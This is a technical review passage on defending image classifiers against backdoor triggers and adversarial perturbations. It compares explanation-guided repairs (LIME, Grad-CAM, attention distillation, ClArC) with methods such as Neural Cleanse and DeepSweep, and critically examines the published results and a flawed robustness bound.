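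None of these criteria measures relevance to the task, so *Explainability-Guided Defense* (Wang, Nayyem and colleagues, 2026) adds a reference network, a well-trained ResNet-50. The paper treats an important feature as irrelevant if the ResNet-50 does not also rely on it, although its formal rule still flags any feature that crosses a threshold. With poisoned data, the comparison would help only if the ResNet-50 had learned from clean pictures. Otherwise both networks could rely on the trigger, which would then pass as relevant. A defender who had a trustworthy ResNet-50 for the same classes could use it instead of the suspect network.

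### Results against evasion

Nayyem and colleagues compared an ordinary ResNet-18 with a refined one. They attacked both with FGSM and with projected gradient descent (PGD), the stronger, multi-step attack that Čiuladaitė also used. The table gives accuracy in per cent:

| Dataset | Attack | Ordinary network | Refined network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | None | about 87 | about 85 |
| CIFAR-10 | FGSM, ε = 0.01 | 54.29 | 72.59 |
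| CIFAR-10 | FGSM, ε = 0.03 | 21.95 | 50.05 |
| CIFAR-10 | PGD, ε = 0.01 | 44.06 | 71.41 |
| CIFAR-10 | PGD, ε = 0.03 | 2.81 | 39.15 |
| CIFAR-100 | None | about 61 | about 55 |
| CIFAR-100 | FGSM, ε = 0.03 | 11.38 | 24.62 |
| CIFAR-100 | PGD, ε = 0.01 | 27.61 | 41.41 |

The gains are large, but every attack in the table alters images at test time. The training data contained no poison, so the experiments do not measure a trigger's attack success rate.

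The 2026 paper repeats the figures for CIFAR-10 under attack, but for CIFAR-100 under PGD at ε = 0.01 it gives 23.06 and 41.96 per cent instead of 27.61 and 41.41. Its main addition is a table for CIFAR-10-C, a version of CIFAR-10 with noise, blur, fog and other corruptions. Averaged over 12 corruptions, accuracy under PGD rose from 50.47 to 84.81 per cent at ε = 0.01 and from 1.79 to 60.44 per cent at ε = 0.03.

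These averages are hard to reconcile with the other results. At ε = 0.01, the refined network correctly classified 71.41 per cent of attacked pictures without corruption, yet 84.81 per cent of pictures that were both corrupted and attacked. Similarly, in 2024 Nayyem and colleagues reported 90.72 per cent accuracy under PGD for pictures with altered brightness, but only about 85 per cent for clean, unattacked pictures and about 70 per cent for most corrupted ones without an attack. An attack designed to cause errors should not raise accuracy, except by accident on a few pictures, so the figures can't all describe the same network on comparable pictures. Perhaps the researchers trained separate networks on corrupted pictures, and versions of the same photograph ended up in both the training and test sets.

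At ε = 0.03, the refined network classified 57.48 per cent of foggy pictures correctly under FGSM but only 2.01 per cent under PGD. Training on one-step attacks can teach a network to resist those attacks without making it robust more generally, so the PGD results are a better guide to robustness.

It is also unclear how much LIME contributed. The ordinary network had no masking, gradient penalty or adversarial training, while the refined one had a combination of them. Adversarial training is an established defence against these attacks and could account for most of the improvement by itself. The 2024 paper does not compare the refined network with one that had the same adversarial training but no LIME, which would be needed to isolate LIME's share. The 2026 paper's conclusion mentions ablation studies, in which researchers switch off one component at a time, but the paper reports no results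 from them.

### A missing term in the 2026 bound

Wang and colleagues also derive a lower limit on the size of any change that could alter the network's answer. The margin is the score of the correct class minus the score of a rival class, and g is the gradient of the margin with respect to the pixels. If the attacker can change every pixel value by at most the same amount, a linear approximation shows that altering the answer takes a change of at least

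margin / Σ over all i of |gᵢ|

The proof assumes that refinement has reduced the gradient of every feature in F to at most a small number η. It then sets those gradients to zero, which leaves only the features outside F in the denominator. The correct denominator is

Σ over i outside F of |gᵢ| + Σ over i in F of |gᵢ|

The published bound omits the second sum, which can be as large as |F|η. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 pixel values. Suppose that 1,000 of them are in F with gradients of 0.01 each, the other gradients add up to 5, and the margin is 1. Under the published formula, no change below 1/5, or 0.2, can alter the answer. The true limit is 1/(5 + 10), or about 0.07.

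The published formula also uses only the gradient of the correct class's score, although an attacker can raise the rival class's score at the same time. Small gradients make evasion harder, but the bound overstates the protection they give.

### Why robustness to small changes need not remove a trigger

Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) point out in *DeepSweep* that an evader has to keep changes small, while a poisoner can choose a trigger of any size, place and content. On a pixel scale from 0 to 1, a limit of ε = 0.03 lets each pixel change by about 8 brightness levels out of 255. A white patch on a dark corner changes the pixels there by nearly 255 levels. A network can be stable under changes within the ε limit and still respond to the patch.

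The two-feature classifier with five poisoned pictures had weights of 0.95 on shape and −1.39 on the sticker. An evader who can shift both features by 0.03 lowers the score of a clear stop sign from 0.95 to 0.88, and the answer stays "stop". The classifier is therefore robust to shifts of this size, but a whole sticker lowers the score to −0.44.

Adversarial training could even strengthen a backdoor if the poison stays in the training set. Because the method uses each picture's existing label, it would train the network to classify a stop sign with a sticker as a speed limit sign even when noise partly obscures the sticker. The gradient penalty might have no effect on clean pictures, because neurons that respond only to the trigger are inactive on them.

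Masking is the most promising part of the method. If LIME flagged the sticker in the poisoned training pictures, masking would remove the pattern the network had linked to the wrong label. An experiment with real poisoned data would be needed to show whether LIME flags the sticker often enough to stop the attack.

### Aligning activation maps

Li, Lyu and colleagues (2021) tested another map-guided repair on real backdoors in *Neural Attention Distillation*. They assume the defender has a backdoored network and a clean 5 per cent of the training set. The defender first fine-tunes a copy of the network on the clean pictures. This copy, the teacher, still has some of the backdoor but responds less strongly to the trigger. The defender then trains the original network, the student, to classify the clean pictures correctly while matching the teacher's attention maps.

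An attention map shows where a layer is active. For a layer with feature maps F₁, F₂ and so on, Li and colleagues square the value of each feature map at each position and add them up:

A = F₁² + F₂² + …

The student's loss is

classification loss + β Σ over layers of ‖A_T/‖A_T‖ − A_S/‖A_S‖‖

where A_T and A_S are the maps of the teacher and the student. The division by ‖A‖ means that only the pattern of activity counts, not its overall strength. Unlike Grad-CAM, this map does not depend on a class or use gradients.

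Li and colleagues planted six kinds of backdoor, five on CIFAR-10 and one on German traffic signs. They gave every repair method the same clean pictures:

| Repair | Average attack success rate | Highest rate for any attack | Average clean accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 99.04% | 100% | 83.50% |
| Fine-tuning | 37.36% | 75.08% | 80.61% |
| Fine-pruning | 67.00% | 99.73% | 80.50% |
| Mode connectivity repair | 25.59% | 64.33% | 79.81% |
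| Neural Attention Distillation | 7.22% | 19.63% | 80.83% |

The fine-tuning row provides a comparison that the LIME papers lack. It uses the same pictures and the same random crops and flips, so matching the maps probably accounts for most of the difference between 37.36 and 7.22 per cent. Fine-pruning removes neurons that are inactive on clean pictures, then fine-tunes the network. Li and colleagues suspect that fine-pruning did badly because their small network had few neurons in its last convolutional layer, and the same neurons served both the trigger and the ordinary classes.

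The method depends on having enough clean data. With 1 per cent of the training set instead of 5, the average attack success rate after repair was 35.93 per cent. Li and colleagues also set β separately for each attack, but a defender who does not know the attack cannot do this. They suggest raising β until clean accuracy falls below an acceptable level, but that procedure might not reproduce the results in the table.

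*Eliminating Backdoor Triggers for Deep Neural Networks Using Attention Relation Graph Distillation* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2022) extends Neural Attention Distillation by also matching how the attention maps of different layers relate to one another. Xia and colleagues report attack success rates up to 94.85 per cent lower than with Neural Attention Distillation, and clean accuracy up to 3.23 per cent higher. These are the largest improvements across six attacks, so the typical improvement was smaller.

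### Removing an artefact that the network has learned

Anders, Weber and colleagues (2019), in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, study accidental shortcuts, such as a watermark that appears mostly on pictures of one class. They name these artefacts after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its examiner's body language. An artefact usually appears in correctly labelled images, alongside real evidence for the class, whereas an ordinary backdoor trigger has to override the evidence for another class. Anders and colleagues therefore expect artefacts to influence the network less than triggers do and to be harder to detect. A clean-label backdoor such as Alberti and colleagues' blue pixel falls in between, because an attacker plants it but the labels are correct.

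To find artefacts, they compute layer-wise relevance maps for a whole class and cluster them. A cluster of maps that highlight the same corner may indicate a watermark, and a person then decides whether the feature is legitimate. Next, they collect the network's activations for pictures with and without the artefact and train a linear classifier to separate the two groups. The classifier's weight vector, scaled to length 1 and written v, is the direction in which the artefact moves the activations.

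They call the correction Class Artifact Compensation, or ClArC, and propose two versions. The augmentative version adds the artefact to pictures of other classes and continues training, so that the artefact no longer predicts one class. The projective version requires no further training. It inserts a step that replaces each activation vector h with

h′ = h − v(v·h) + v(v·z)

where z is the average activation for pictures without the artefact. This gives every picture the same value in direction v and leaves the other directions alone. In the two-feature classifier, v points along the sticker feature and the average sticker value on ordinary signs is 0. The step resets the sticker value to 0, and the score of a stickered stop sign rises from −0.44 to 0.95.

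A deep network may not represent the artefact in a separate direction. If the direction for a watermark overlaps with that for a real feature, the projection removes part of both. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025) calls this "collateral damage" and describes a reactive version that corrects only pictures in which the artefact seems to be present. *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025) instead adjusts the directions of different concepts so that they are closer to perpendicular. Maps produced with the adjusted direction for a timestamp artefact located the timestamp more accurately.

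Another successor, Right Reason ClArC, continues training with a penalty on the network's sensitivity in direction v. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) found that this method generally did better than both original versions. According to the study, a network that keeps learning after a projection may encode the artefact in a new direction, which would undo the correction.

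Anders and colleagues tested ClArC on coloured digits, ImageNet, photographs of faces and pictures of skin lesions, and report that it greatly reduced the networks' reliance on artefacts. These experiments are closer to backdoor repair than the LIME experiments are, because the networks had learned something unwanted from their training data. But an attacker chooses a trigger to be strong and hard to find, so the defender may have no examples of it, and cannot estimate v without them.

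### From Grad-CAM to pruning

In *Defending against Backdoor Attack on Deep Neural Networks*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2019) used Grad-CAM to study a backdoor before designing a repair. They trained an AlexNet on German traffic signs, with a small square as the trigger. The Grad-CAM map for the target class highlighted the square in triggered pictures and showed little response in clean ones.

This suggested that a few neurons become unusually active when the trigger is present. They examined the 128 feature maps in the last convolutional layer and summarised each by the sum of its values, the square root of the sum of their squares, and its largest value. The largest value separated triggered pictures from clean ones best. They therefore pruned neurons whose largest value exceeded a threshold, which they lowered step by step while monitoring accuracy on clean pictures.

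At a threshold of 7, the attack success rate fell from 81.61 to 48.42 per cent and clean accuracy from 96.91 to 95.21 per cent. At 6, attack success was still 42.99 per cent, and clean accuracy fell to 91.38 per cent. A trigger that works almost half the time is still a serious backdoor, although Xu and colleagues call the method effective. They used Grad-CAM only for clues about where to look, and the pruning rule itself uses plain activations. They tested only one network and one attack.

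### LIME as a check on a finished repair

*DeepSweep* repairs a backdoored network with image distortions. Qiu and colleagues searched 71 common transformations for those that disrupt triggers but leave pictures recognisable. They fine-tune the network for five epochs on 10,000 clean pictures distorted by six of these transformations. At test time, they also blur each picture with two filters and randomly shift, rotate and rescale it.

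They chose the transformations using three attacks and tested the result on five others. Across all eight attacks, the average success rate fell from 95.4 to 5.3 per cent and clean accuracy from 90.7 to 83.1 per cent. Both parts of the repair mattered. On a face-recognition network with a square trigger, fine-tuning alone could leave the attack success rate at 100 per cent, while the full method reduced it to 1.5 per cent.

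Qiu and colleagues used LIME only to evaluate the repair. They show explanations for two triggered faces, one with a watermark and one with a square. LIME highlighted the trigger before the repair and the face afterwards. This supports the claim that the network no longer relied on the trigger in those two pictures. The attack success rate is stronger evidence, because it measures the attack directly on many more pictures.

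### Repairs that use no explanations

Wang, Yao and colleagues present a strong alternative to explanation-guided repair in *Neural Cleanse*. For each class, they search for the smallest pattern that makes the network assign all pictures to that class, and they suspect the class whose pattern is unusually small. They use this pattern as a reconstructed trigger. To make the network unlearn the backdoor, they take 10 per cent of the clean training pictures, add the reconstructed trigger to a fifth of them, keep the correct labels and fine-tune for one epoch. For one face network, they had to use all the training pictures because there were so few.

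They also fine-tuned the networks on clean pictures alone, to see how much the trigger added. The table gives the attack success rates for four networks with patch backdoors:

| Network | Before repair | After fine-tuning with the reconstructed trigger | After fine-tuning on clean pictures only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Handwritten digits | 99.90% | 0.57% | 93.37% |
| German traffic signs | 97.40% | 0.14% | 95.69% |
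| YouTube faces | 97.20% | 6.70% | 95.10% |
| Celebrity faces | 97.03% | 6.09% | 93.30% |

Clean pictures may have so little effect because, as in the two-feature classifier, they hardly change the weights that respond to the trigger. When the network misclassifies a stickered stop sign labeled "stop", training can reduce the error by changing those weights.

Li and colleagues fine-tuned on clean images for ten epochs with random crops, flips and blanked-out squares. This was much more effective and reduced a patch backdoor's success rate to 17.18 per cent. A researcher could therefore make almost any repair look good by comparing it with a weak version of fine-tuning.

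On the traffic signs, Neural Cleanse's detection failed when the trigger was larger than 14 by 14 pixels. In experiments by Qiu and colleagues, it also failed to identify the target class when triggers were faint or when every class was a target. Even when they supplied the correct class in those cases, the attack success rate after repair averaged 38.9 per cent.

*Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues, 2025) describes a more recent method that works on the network's last hidden layer. It calculates the smallest shift that would move the activations of all the available clean pictures into a given class. An unusually small shift indicates the target class, because the backdoor has already brought that class's boundary close to the others. The method then fine-tunes the network to label each clean picture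 correctly both with and without the shift. It needs only clean pictures (5 per cent of the training set in the main experiments), whereas Projective ClArC, which also works with a direction in the network's activations, needs examples of the artefact to find that direction.

Over six attacks on CIFAR-10, each with a 10 per cent poisoning rate, the method of Iwahana and colleagues reduced the average attack success rate from 99.71 to 2.43 per cent and clean accuracy from 93.73 to 92.24 per cent. FT-SAM, a modified form of fine-tuning, did slightly better, with 2.02 and 92.86 per cent. On German traffic signs, however, FT-SAM left an attack success rate of 34.09 per cent, compared with 2.39 per cent for the method of Iwahana and colleagues. None of the eight defences they compared with their own uses LIME or saliency maps.

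| Repair | What guides it | Attacks | Attack success rate before and after | Clean accuracy before and after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neural Attention Distillation | Activation maps | 6 | 99.04% → 7.22% | 83.50% → 80.83% |
| Pruning by largest activation | Activations, after a Grad-CAM study | 1 | 81.61% → 48.42% | 96.91% → 95.21% |
| DeepSweep | Image distortions | 8 | 95.4% → 5.3% | 90.7% → 83.1% |
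| Neural Cleanse, patch backdoors | Reconstructed trigger | 4 | 97.9% → 3.4% | 97.1% → 96.5% |
| Fine-pruning, tested by Iwahana and colleagues | Inactive neurons | 6 | 99.71% → 19.57% | 93.73% → 93.48% |
| Latent reconstruction | Shift in the last hidden layer | 6 | 99.71% → 2.43% | 93.73% → 92.24% |

The rows come from different networks, attacks and datasets, so small differences between them mean little. Average attack success after fine-pruning, for example, ranged from 19.57 per cent in one set of CIFAR-10 experiments to 67.00 per cent in the mostly CIFAR-10 experiments of Li and colleagues. Still, to match the best methods that don't use explanations, a LIME-guided repair would have to reduce attack success to a few per cent while lowering clean accuracy by only one or two points.

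### A fair test of LIME-guided repair

An experiment on CIFAR-10 could show whether LIME helps:

1. **Poison.** Add a small patch to 1 per cent of the training pictures and change their labels to the target class. Train ten networks on this data and ten on clean data. Repeat with a faint trigger that covers the whole picture.
2. **Confirm the backdoor.** Measure attack success and clean accuracy on test pictures that play no part in the later steps.
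3. **Explain.** Run LIME on the training pictures, for the class that each one is labelled with. Choose the rule for flagging superpixels in advance, without using the trigger's location.
4. **Mask or relabel.** Hide the flagged superpixels. If the network then gives a picture a different class, either remove the picture or use the new class as its label.
5. **Retrain.** Start every repair from the same backdoored weights, with the same number of epochs, random crops and adversarial training, if any.
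6. **Retrain without LIME.** Run one control with nothing masked or relabelled, and another that masks the same number of randomly chosen superpixels.
7. **Measure again.** Compare attack success and clean accuracy between the LIME repair and the controls.

The choice in step 4 affects clean accuracy. Solving the two-feature example again with five poisoned stop signs gives these scores, where a positive score means "stop":

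| Treatment of the five poisoned pictures | Score of a clear stop sign | Score of the same sign with a sticker |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leave them as they are | 0.95 | −0.44 |
| Mask the sticker but keep the wrong label | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Remove the pictures | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Keep the sticker and correct the label | 0.98 | 0.99 |

Masking disables the trigger here, but five ordinary-looking stop signs still have the label "speed limit", and these wrong labels lower the score of every stop sign. They could do more damage with more poisoned images, or in a network that can memorise individual pictures.

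The control with random masks is necessary because hiding parts of pictures is a common way to make training more robust, whether or not the hidden parts matter. If LIME and random masking both reduced attack success from 100 to 10 per cent, LIME would have added only computing time. The explanations would account for the difference if attack success fell to 10 per cent with LIME but stayed at 90 per cent in both controls. The ten clean networks should go through the same repair, because an owner who only suspects poisoning needs to know how much accuracy the network would lose if it had no backdoor.

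## Evidence on whether the explanations themselves can be trusted

Two runs of LIME on the same picture and network usually give somewhat different coefficients, so a repair that masks the flagged superpixels may mask different ones each time. Gradient-based maps are repeatable, but some depend surprisingly little on what the network has learned. These weaknesses exist even without an attacker, but someone who supplies a backdoored network can also train it so that its explanations are misleading. Researchers have begun to test defences against this.

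### Why LIME's answer varies

LIME chooses its masks at random, which adds sampling error to every coefficient. As in the four-superpixel example, each coefficient is roughly the difference between two averages, and with n random masks each average covers about n/2 of them. If the network's outputs scatter around LIME's linear fit with standard deviation σ, each average has a standard error of σ/√(n/2), and the difference has a standard error of

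SE(βⱼ) ≈ 2σ/√n

Halving the error therefore takes four times as many masks. Suppose that σ is 0.2 and that two superpixels have true coefficients of 0.05 and 0.04:

| Masks | Standard error of each coefficient | Chance that LIME ranks the two in the wrong order |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 0.040 | 43% |
| 1,000 | 0.013 | 29% |
| 4,000 | 0.006 | 13% |
| 10,000 | 0.004 | 4% |

Errors of this size hardly matter for a trigger that sits in one superpixel and has a coefficient of 0.90. But if a trigger spans ten superpixels and works only when all ten are visible, their true coefficients are about 0.0018, roughly the same as the standard error with 1,000 masks. Only one random mask in 1,024 shows all ten superpixels, so about 38 per cent of 1,000-mask runs would include no such mask. Reducing the error to a tenth of the coefficient would take about 100,000 masks.

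Using more masks does not fix errors caused by the segmentation. If the superpixel boundaries cut a trigger into four pieces and the network needs all four, each piece has a coefficient of 0.11 instead of the 0.90 that the trigger would have in a single superpixel, and adding masks only makes the estimate of 0.11 more precise. Changing the segmentation algorithm or its settings can therefore move a trigger up or down LIME's ranking even though the network is the same. Fixing the random seed makes the result repeatable but no more accurate. A defender learns more by running LIME several times with different seeds and segmentations and looking for regions that repeatedly rank high.

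Stadler, Müller and Harman (2025), in *Green LIME*, report that instability is the most frequent criticism of LIME, and that a feature can seem to raise the prediction in one run and lower it in the next. They propose replacing LIME's random samples with ones chosen using the statistical design of experiments. Their method searches for the sample points that minimize the combined expected error of the coefficients, then scatters the samples closely around those points.

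They tested this on a curve with a single input feature. At each of 11 points on the curve, they computed 100 explanations with ordinary LIME and 100 with designed samples, using ten samples per explanation. The designed samples reduced the average error at ten of the points, by amounts ranging from less than 0.1 per cent to about 21 per cent. At the other point, on the edge of the data, they increased it by 35 per cent. The biggest difference was in the direction of the slope. At one point, LIME's line had an average correlation of 0.39 with the curve, compared with 0.96 for the designed samples. Since a straight line's correlation with a given curve depends only on whether the line slopes up or down, LIME must have had the direction wrong in about 30 per cent of runs.

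Stadler and colleagues suggest extending the method to image masks but have not tried it. The extension would probably help most when the defender can run the network only a few times. With 60 superpixels and 100 random masks, chance imbalances between the masks make the standard error about 60 per cent larger than it would be with perfectly balanced masks. With LIME's default of 1,000 masks, the increase is only about 3 per cent.

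### Maps that barely change when the weights are random

An explanation of a network should depend on what the network has learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested this in two ways. The first test replaced a trained network's weights with random values, layer by layer from the output to the input, and compared the maps at each stage with the original. The second trained networks on data with shuffled labels until they had memorised more than 95 per cent of the labels, then compared their maps with those of networks trained on the correct labels.

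Gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed substantially in both tests. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM maps stayed almost the same even when every weight was random. Guided backpropagation discards negative gradients during the backward pass, and its maps look much like the output of an edge detector. Integrated gradients and the gradient multiplied by the input were harder to judge. The outline of a bird remained visible in their maps after the researchers randomised several blocks of layers, although the signs of the values no longer matched those in the original maps.

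The result also depends on how one compares the maps. Measured by structural similarity, the Grad-CAM maps of an Inception v3 network stayed about as close to the original maps as those of the two guided methods. Adebayo and colleagues still count Grad-CAM among the methods that passed, because its maps changed visibly and by other measures.

Guided Grad-CAM had the highest average overlap with the planted trigger in Lin and colleagues' experiments, yet it failed the 2018 tests, so some of that overlap may simply reflect the sharp edges of a pasted square. The 2018 tests did not include LIME, but it cannot fail in quite the same way, because its coefficients come entirely from the network's outputs. If random weights made those outputs nearly constant, all the coefficients would be close to zero. A user who sees only the top five superpixels might not notice, since LIME would still highlight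 five regions that follow the edges in the picture.

Later work has questioned how much the tests prove. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that every method that leaves the gradients unmodified responds to random weights, and that the outcome depends on how the researcher randomises them. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the outcome also depends on the pictures. In a picture of a single digit on a black background, the digit is the only thing any map can highlight, whether or not the network has learned anything.

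The same paper therefore tests the methods on pictures with two objects, such as a digit and a shape, with one network trained to name the digit and another to name the shape. Both the plain gradient map and guided backpropagation highlighted the object that determined the label, and their maps looked different from those of a random network. The paper concludes that these results give no reason to prefer one method over the other. These experiments resemble a backdoor more closely than the original ones do, because a picture of a stop sign with a sticker also contains two objects. Even so, they support using guided backpropagation only after checking it on a clean network, because in Adebayo's later experiments with hospital tags, its maps also highlighted tags that the network ignored.

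### The lung-nodule comparison

Woods, Chen and Teuscher (2019), in *Adversarial Explanations for Understanding Image Classification Decisions and Improved Neural Network Robustness*, checked LIME and Grad-CAM against an evasion attack. They trained a network to find lung nodules using 247 chest X-rays, 154 of which contained a nodule. The network found 66 per cent of the nodules when allowed to propose five locations per X-ray. For one X-ray, they computed both explanations and then looked for a very small change to the pixels that would reverse the network's answer. They reasoned that if an explanation is reliable, the change should fall mainly in the regions it highlights.

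Neither LIME's explanation nor the Grad-CAM map matched the altered pixels. Woods and colleagues found that LIME's superpixels made little intuitive sense. The Grad-CAM map looked convincing because it highlighted the nodule's high-contrast borders. The researchers concluded that neither method reliably represents the main factors behind the network's output, and they blamed the linear approximations that both use.

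That conclusion is too strong for one X-ray and a mediocre network, and its reasoning has a gap, because the pixels that most easily change an answer need not be the ones that produced it. In the two-feature classifier with five poisoned pictures, a plain stop sign gets its whole score of 0.95 from its shape, so a correct explanation highlights the shape, even though adding a sticker would easily change the answer. The comparison does show that a plausible map is a poor guide to how the network will respond to a slightly different picture.

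Woods and colleagues instead train the network to resist small changes, then use the changes that still alter its classification as the explanation. On the X-ray, the changes needed became larger and more concentrated. But their robust CIFAR-10 network was less accurate on clean pictures, classifying 68.4 per cent correctly, compared with 90.9 per cent for an earlier network that other researchers had made robust by adversarial training. The earlier network was also more accurate against the smallest attacks, but less accurate against larger ones.

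### Networks trained to mislead

Someone can also deliberately make a network's saliency maps wrong. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Adversarial Environments*, a doctoral dissertation by Noppel (2026), describes experiments published by Fang and Choromanska in 2022 in which networks kept predicting accurately while their saliency maps were misleading. LIME is vulnerable too. Slack and colleagues showed in 2020 that a classifier could make biased decisions about people while its LIME explanations looked unbiased. *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* (Baniecki and Biecek, 2023), a survey of more than 50 papers, describes that experiment, which used tables of personal data instead of images.

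Noppel tested Grad-CAM-based defences on tampered CIFAR-10 networks, whose maps looked normal even when the trigger was present. The region that SentiNet cut out had an overlap with the trigger of 0.71 for an ordinary backdoor, but at most 0.01 for the tampered networks. Februus reduced the attack success rate of the ordinary backdoor from 100 to 6.3 per cent but left that of the tampered networks at 99.9 per cent or more. These results are much worse than SentiNet's own adaptive tests suggested, since those tests used an unpoisoned network.

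A defender's conclusions should depend on who trained the network. Noppel's tampered networks came from an attacker who controlled the whole training process, as an outside supplier does. A customer of such a supplier can treat a suspicious map as a reason to investigate, but a normal-looking map is no evidence that the network is clean. The same applies to someone who downloads a network and retrains only its last layers, because the supplier trained the earlier ones.

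An owner who trains a network on pictures of uncertain origin faces a smaller risk, because someone who only contributes pictures does not choose the training objective. Even so, in Noppel's further experiments on photographs from Imagenette, poisoned data alone was enough to mislead LIME. In another set of experiments, the attacker poisoned the data and later altered each triggered test picture to disguise the trigger in the map, which required knowing the network's weights. When Noppel tried the same pictures on other networks with the same architecture and backdoor, the trigger still worked at least 99.8 per cent of the time, but the disguise failed. Keeping the weights private therefore makes the maps harder to manipulate but does not protect against the backdoor.

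### Replacing the normalisation layers

Defences against this kind of tampering are scarce. Baniecki and Biecek list 21 defences for explanations and match none of them to a backdoor or data poisoning attack. Their list does not include *Revealing Vulnerabilities of Neural Networks in Parameter Learning* (Kadir, Addluri and Sonntag, 2024), which presents a defence for tampered networks that requires no retraining.

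It concerns batch normalisation, a step that many convolutional networks apply after each convolution to keep the values in a convenient range. In a finished network, the step changes a value z in a given channel to

γ(z − m)/√(v + ε) + β

Here m and v are the channel's mean and variance as stored during training, ε is a small constant, and γ and β are numbers the network has learned. Kadir and colleagues compared 36 tampered networks with their clean originals. In networks with batch normalisation, the convolutional weights had changed little, and the researchers concluded that γ and β contributed to the attack. Their defence removes γ and β and recalculates m and v from the current batch of images.

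The tests of the defence used CIFAR-10 and German traffic signs. When the trigger was present, some of the networks produced both a wrong class and a false explanation map. Others produced a wrong class but kept the map that the picture would have had without the trigger. Before the defence was applied, every attack in the table succeeded 100 per cent of the time. Map error is the mean squared difference between a network's map and that of a clean network.

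| Dataset | What the trigger changed | Explanation | Attack success after defence | Accuracy on triggered pictures after defence | Map error before and after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | Class and map | Grad-CAM | 1% | 84% | 0.35 → 0.04 |
| CIFAR-10 | Class and map | Gradient map | 4% | 75% | 0.21 → 0.03 |
| CIFAR-10 | Class only | Grad-CAM | 0% | 83% | 0.02 → 0.03 |
| CIFAR-10 | Class only | Gradient map | 3% | 41% | 0.01 → 0.03 |
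| Traffic signs | Class and map | Grad-CAM | 0% | 95% | 0.37 → 0.02 |
| Traffic signs | Class and map | Gradient map | 0% | 95% | 0.37 → 0.03 |
| Traffic signs | Class only | Grad-CAM | 0% | 95% | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| Traffic signs | Class only | Gradient map | 57% | 25% | 0.01 → 0.03 |

For networks tampered with to fool Grad-CAM, both the predictions and the maps on triggered pictures returned close to normal. In the "class only" rows, the low map error before recovery is a sign that the attack worked, because an accurate map would have highlighted the trigger. The useful result in those rows is that the networks predicted the correct class again.

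The defence worked less well when the attacker had targeted gradient maps. On the traffic signs, one of those attacks still succeeded more than half the time. Recovery was also weaker when the attacker had used structural similarity, instead of squared error, to shape the false maps. On CIFAR-10, the error by that measure fell only from 0.50 to 0.40 for gradient maps, compared with 0.56 to 0.14 for Grad-CAM maps. An older proposal, which replaces the network's ReLUs with a smoother function, left attack success at 93 per cent or higher.

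Kadir and colleagues recommend processing more than five pictures at a time, since the defence estimates each channel's mean and variance from the batch. A door camera that checks one face at a time would get less reliable maps. The defence also works by replacing normalisation layers, and the same attacks succeeded every time on networks that had none. A customer who specifies the architecture can require these layers, but someone who downloads a finished network can't choose whether it has them. The experiments also don't show whether the defence would remove an ordinary backdoor learned from poisoned pictures, because the attackers fine-tuned the networks themselves.

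### Training the network to keep its maps stable

Noppel also studied attackers who leave the network alone and change the test picture slightly to alter its Grad-CAM map. Ordinary adversarial training prepares a network for changes that target its prediction. The explanation-aware version prepares it for changes that target the map as well, by adding a penalty to the training loss:

loss on the attacked picture + λ × (distance between the attacked picture's map and the original map)

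The original map is the one the network produced for the unaltered picture before this extra training. Without such a reference, a network could keep the penalty low by producing the same useless map for every picture. Noppel says earlier work had largely overlooked this possibility.

Noppel compared three established forms of adversarial training with explanation-aware versions of each, along with three older methods for stabilising explanations. The tests used CIFAR-10 and allowed each pixel to change by up to 8 levels out of 255. In one test, the attacker tried to make the explanation map show a square while keeping the prediction correct. Seven people had judged sample maps to establish how closely a map had to match the square for the attack to count as successful.

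All three ordinary forms of adversarial training reduced the share of fooled maps to zero, although none of them included attacks on maps in training. Two of the three explanation-aware versions and the three older methods failed to prevent the manipulation. The explanation-aware versions took about six times as long to train. Their main advantage was higher accuracy on clean pictures, often above 80 per cent. Noppel concluded that ordinary adversarial training was the better defence across all the attacks.

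This is useful for an owner worried about altered test images, because the better method also takes fewer resources and is more familiar. But none of these networks contained a backdoor. Adversarial training on a poisoned dataset could make the network's response to a trigger more robust, so the owner would have to remove the poisoned examples before training.

### Comparing methods and testing behaviour

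A defender can also check whether several explanation methods agree. Baniecki and Biecek describe work in which an altered picture fooled one method, but averaging the maps from different methods still gave a result close to the original map. Similarly, Noppel found that in backdoored networks, tampering aimed at one method generally did not carry over to another, except to some extent between Grad-CAM and Relevance-CAM, a similar method that uses relevance propagation.

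However, an attacker who expects the comparison can prepare for it. Noppel produced networks for which gradient maps, Grad-CAM and Relevance-CAM were all misleading at once. Averaging a gradient map over noisy copies of the picture helped slightly until the attacker took the averaging into account. Noppel thinks an attacker probably couldn't prepare for every method, so the defender benefits from choosing the methods after receiving the network and keeping the choice secret. The methods should work differently, as Grad-CAM and LIME do. Gradient times input and basic relevance propagation would be a poor pair because they give the same result in many networks, where their agreement adds no evidence.

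Disagreement between explanations is harder to interpret because explanations of clean networks also disagree, partly due to LIME's random masks and Grad-CAM's coarse grid. Before treating disagreement as a warning, the defender needs to know how much to expect from a clean network of the same kind.

Testing the network's behaviour gives more direct evidence. Suppose the two-feature classifier gives a stickered stop sign a score of −0.44, which means "speed limit", and a misleading map highlights the octagon. Covering the octagon sets the shape to 0 and lowers the score to −1.39. The answer is still "speed limit", so the octagon cannot have been the reason for it. Covering the sticker raises the score to 0.95 and changes the answer to "stop".

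The test works only if the defender covers the right region at some point. SentiNet and Februus also test or repair the picture itself, but they use Grad-CAM to choose the region, so tampering with the map defeated them. A safer procedure covers every part of the picture in turn, as the occlusion test does, and also covers combinations of parts.

Covering part of a picture can make it look unlike real data, and a classifier built to deceive can then treat it differently. Slack and colleagues' result depended on this difference between LIME's altered inputs and real data. Several of the defences in Baniecki and Biecek's survey therefore use more realistic alterations or discard the abnormal ones. Most of this research used tabular data, but filling the covered region with generated content, as Februus and TRIM do, is a similar precaution for pictures.
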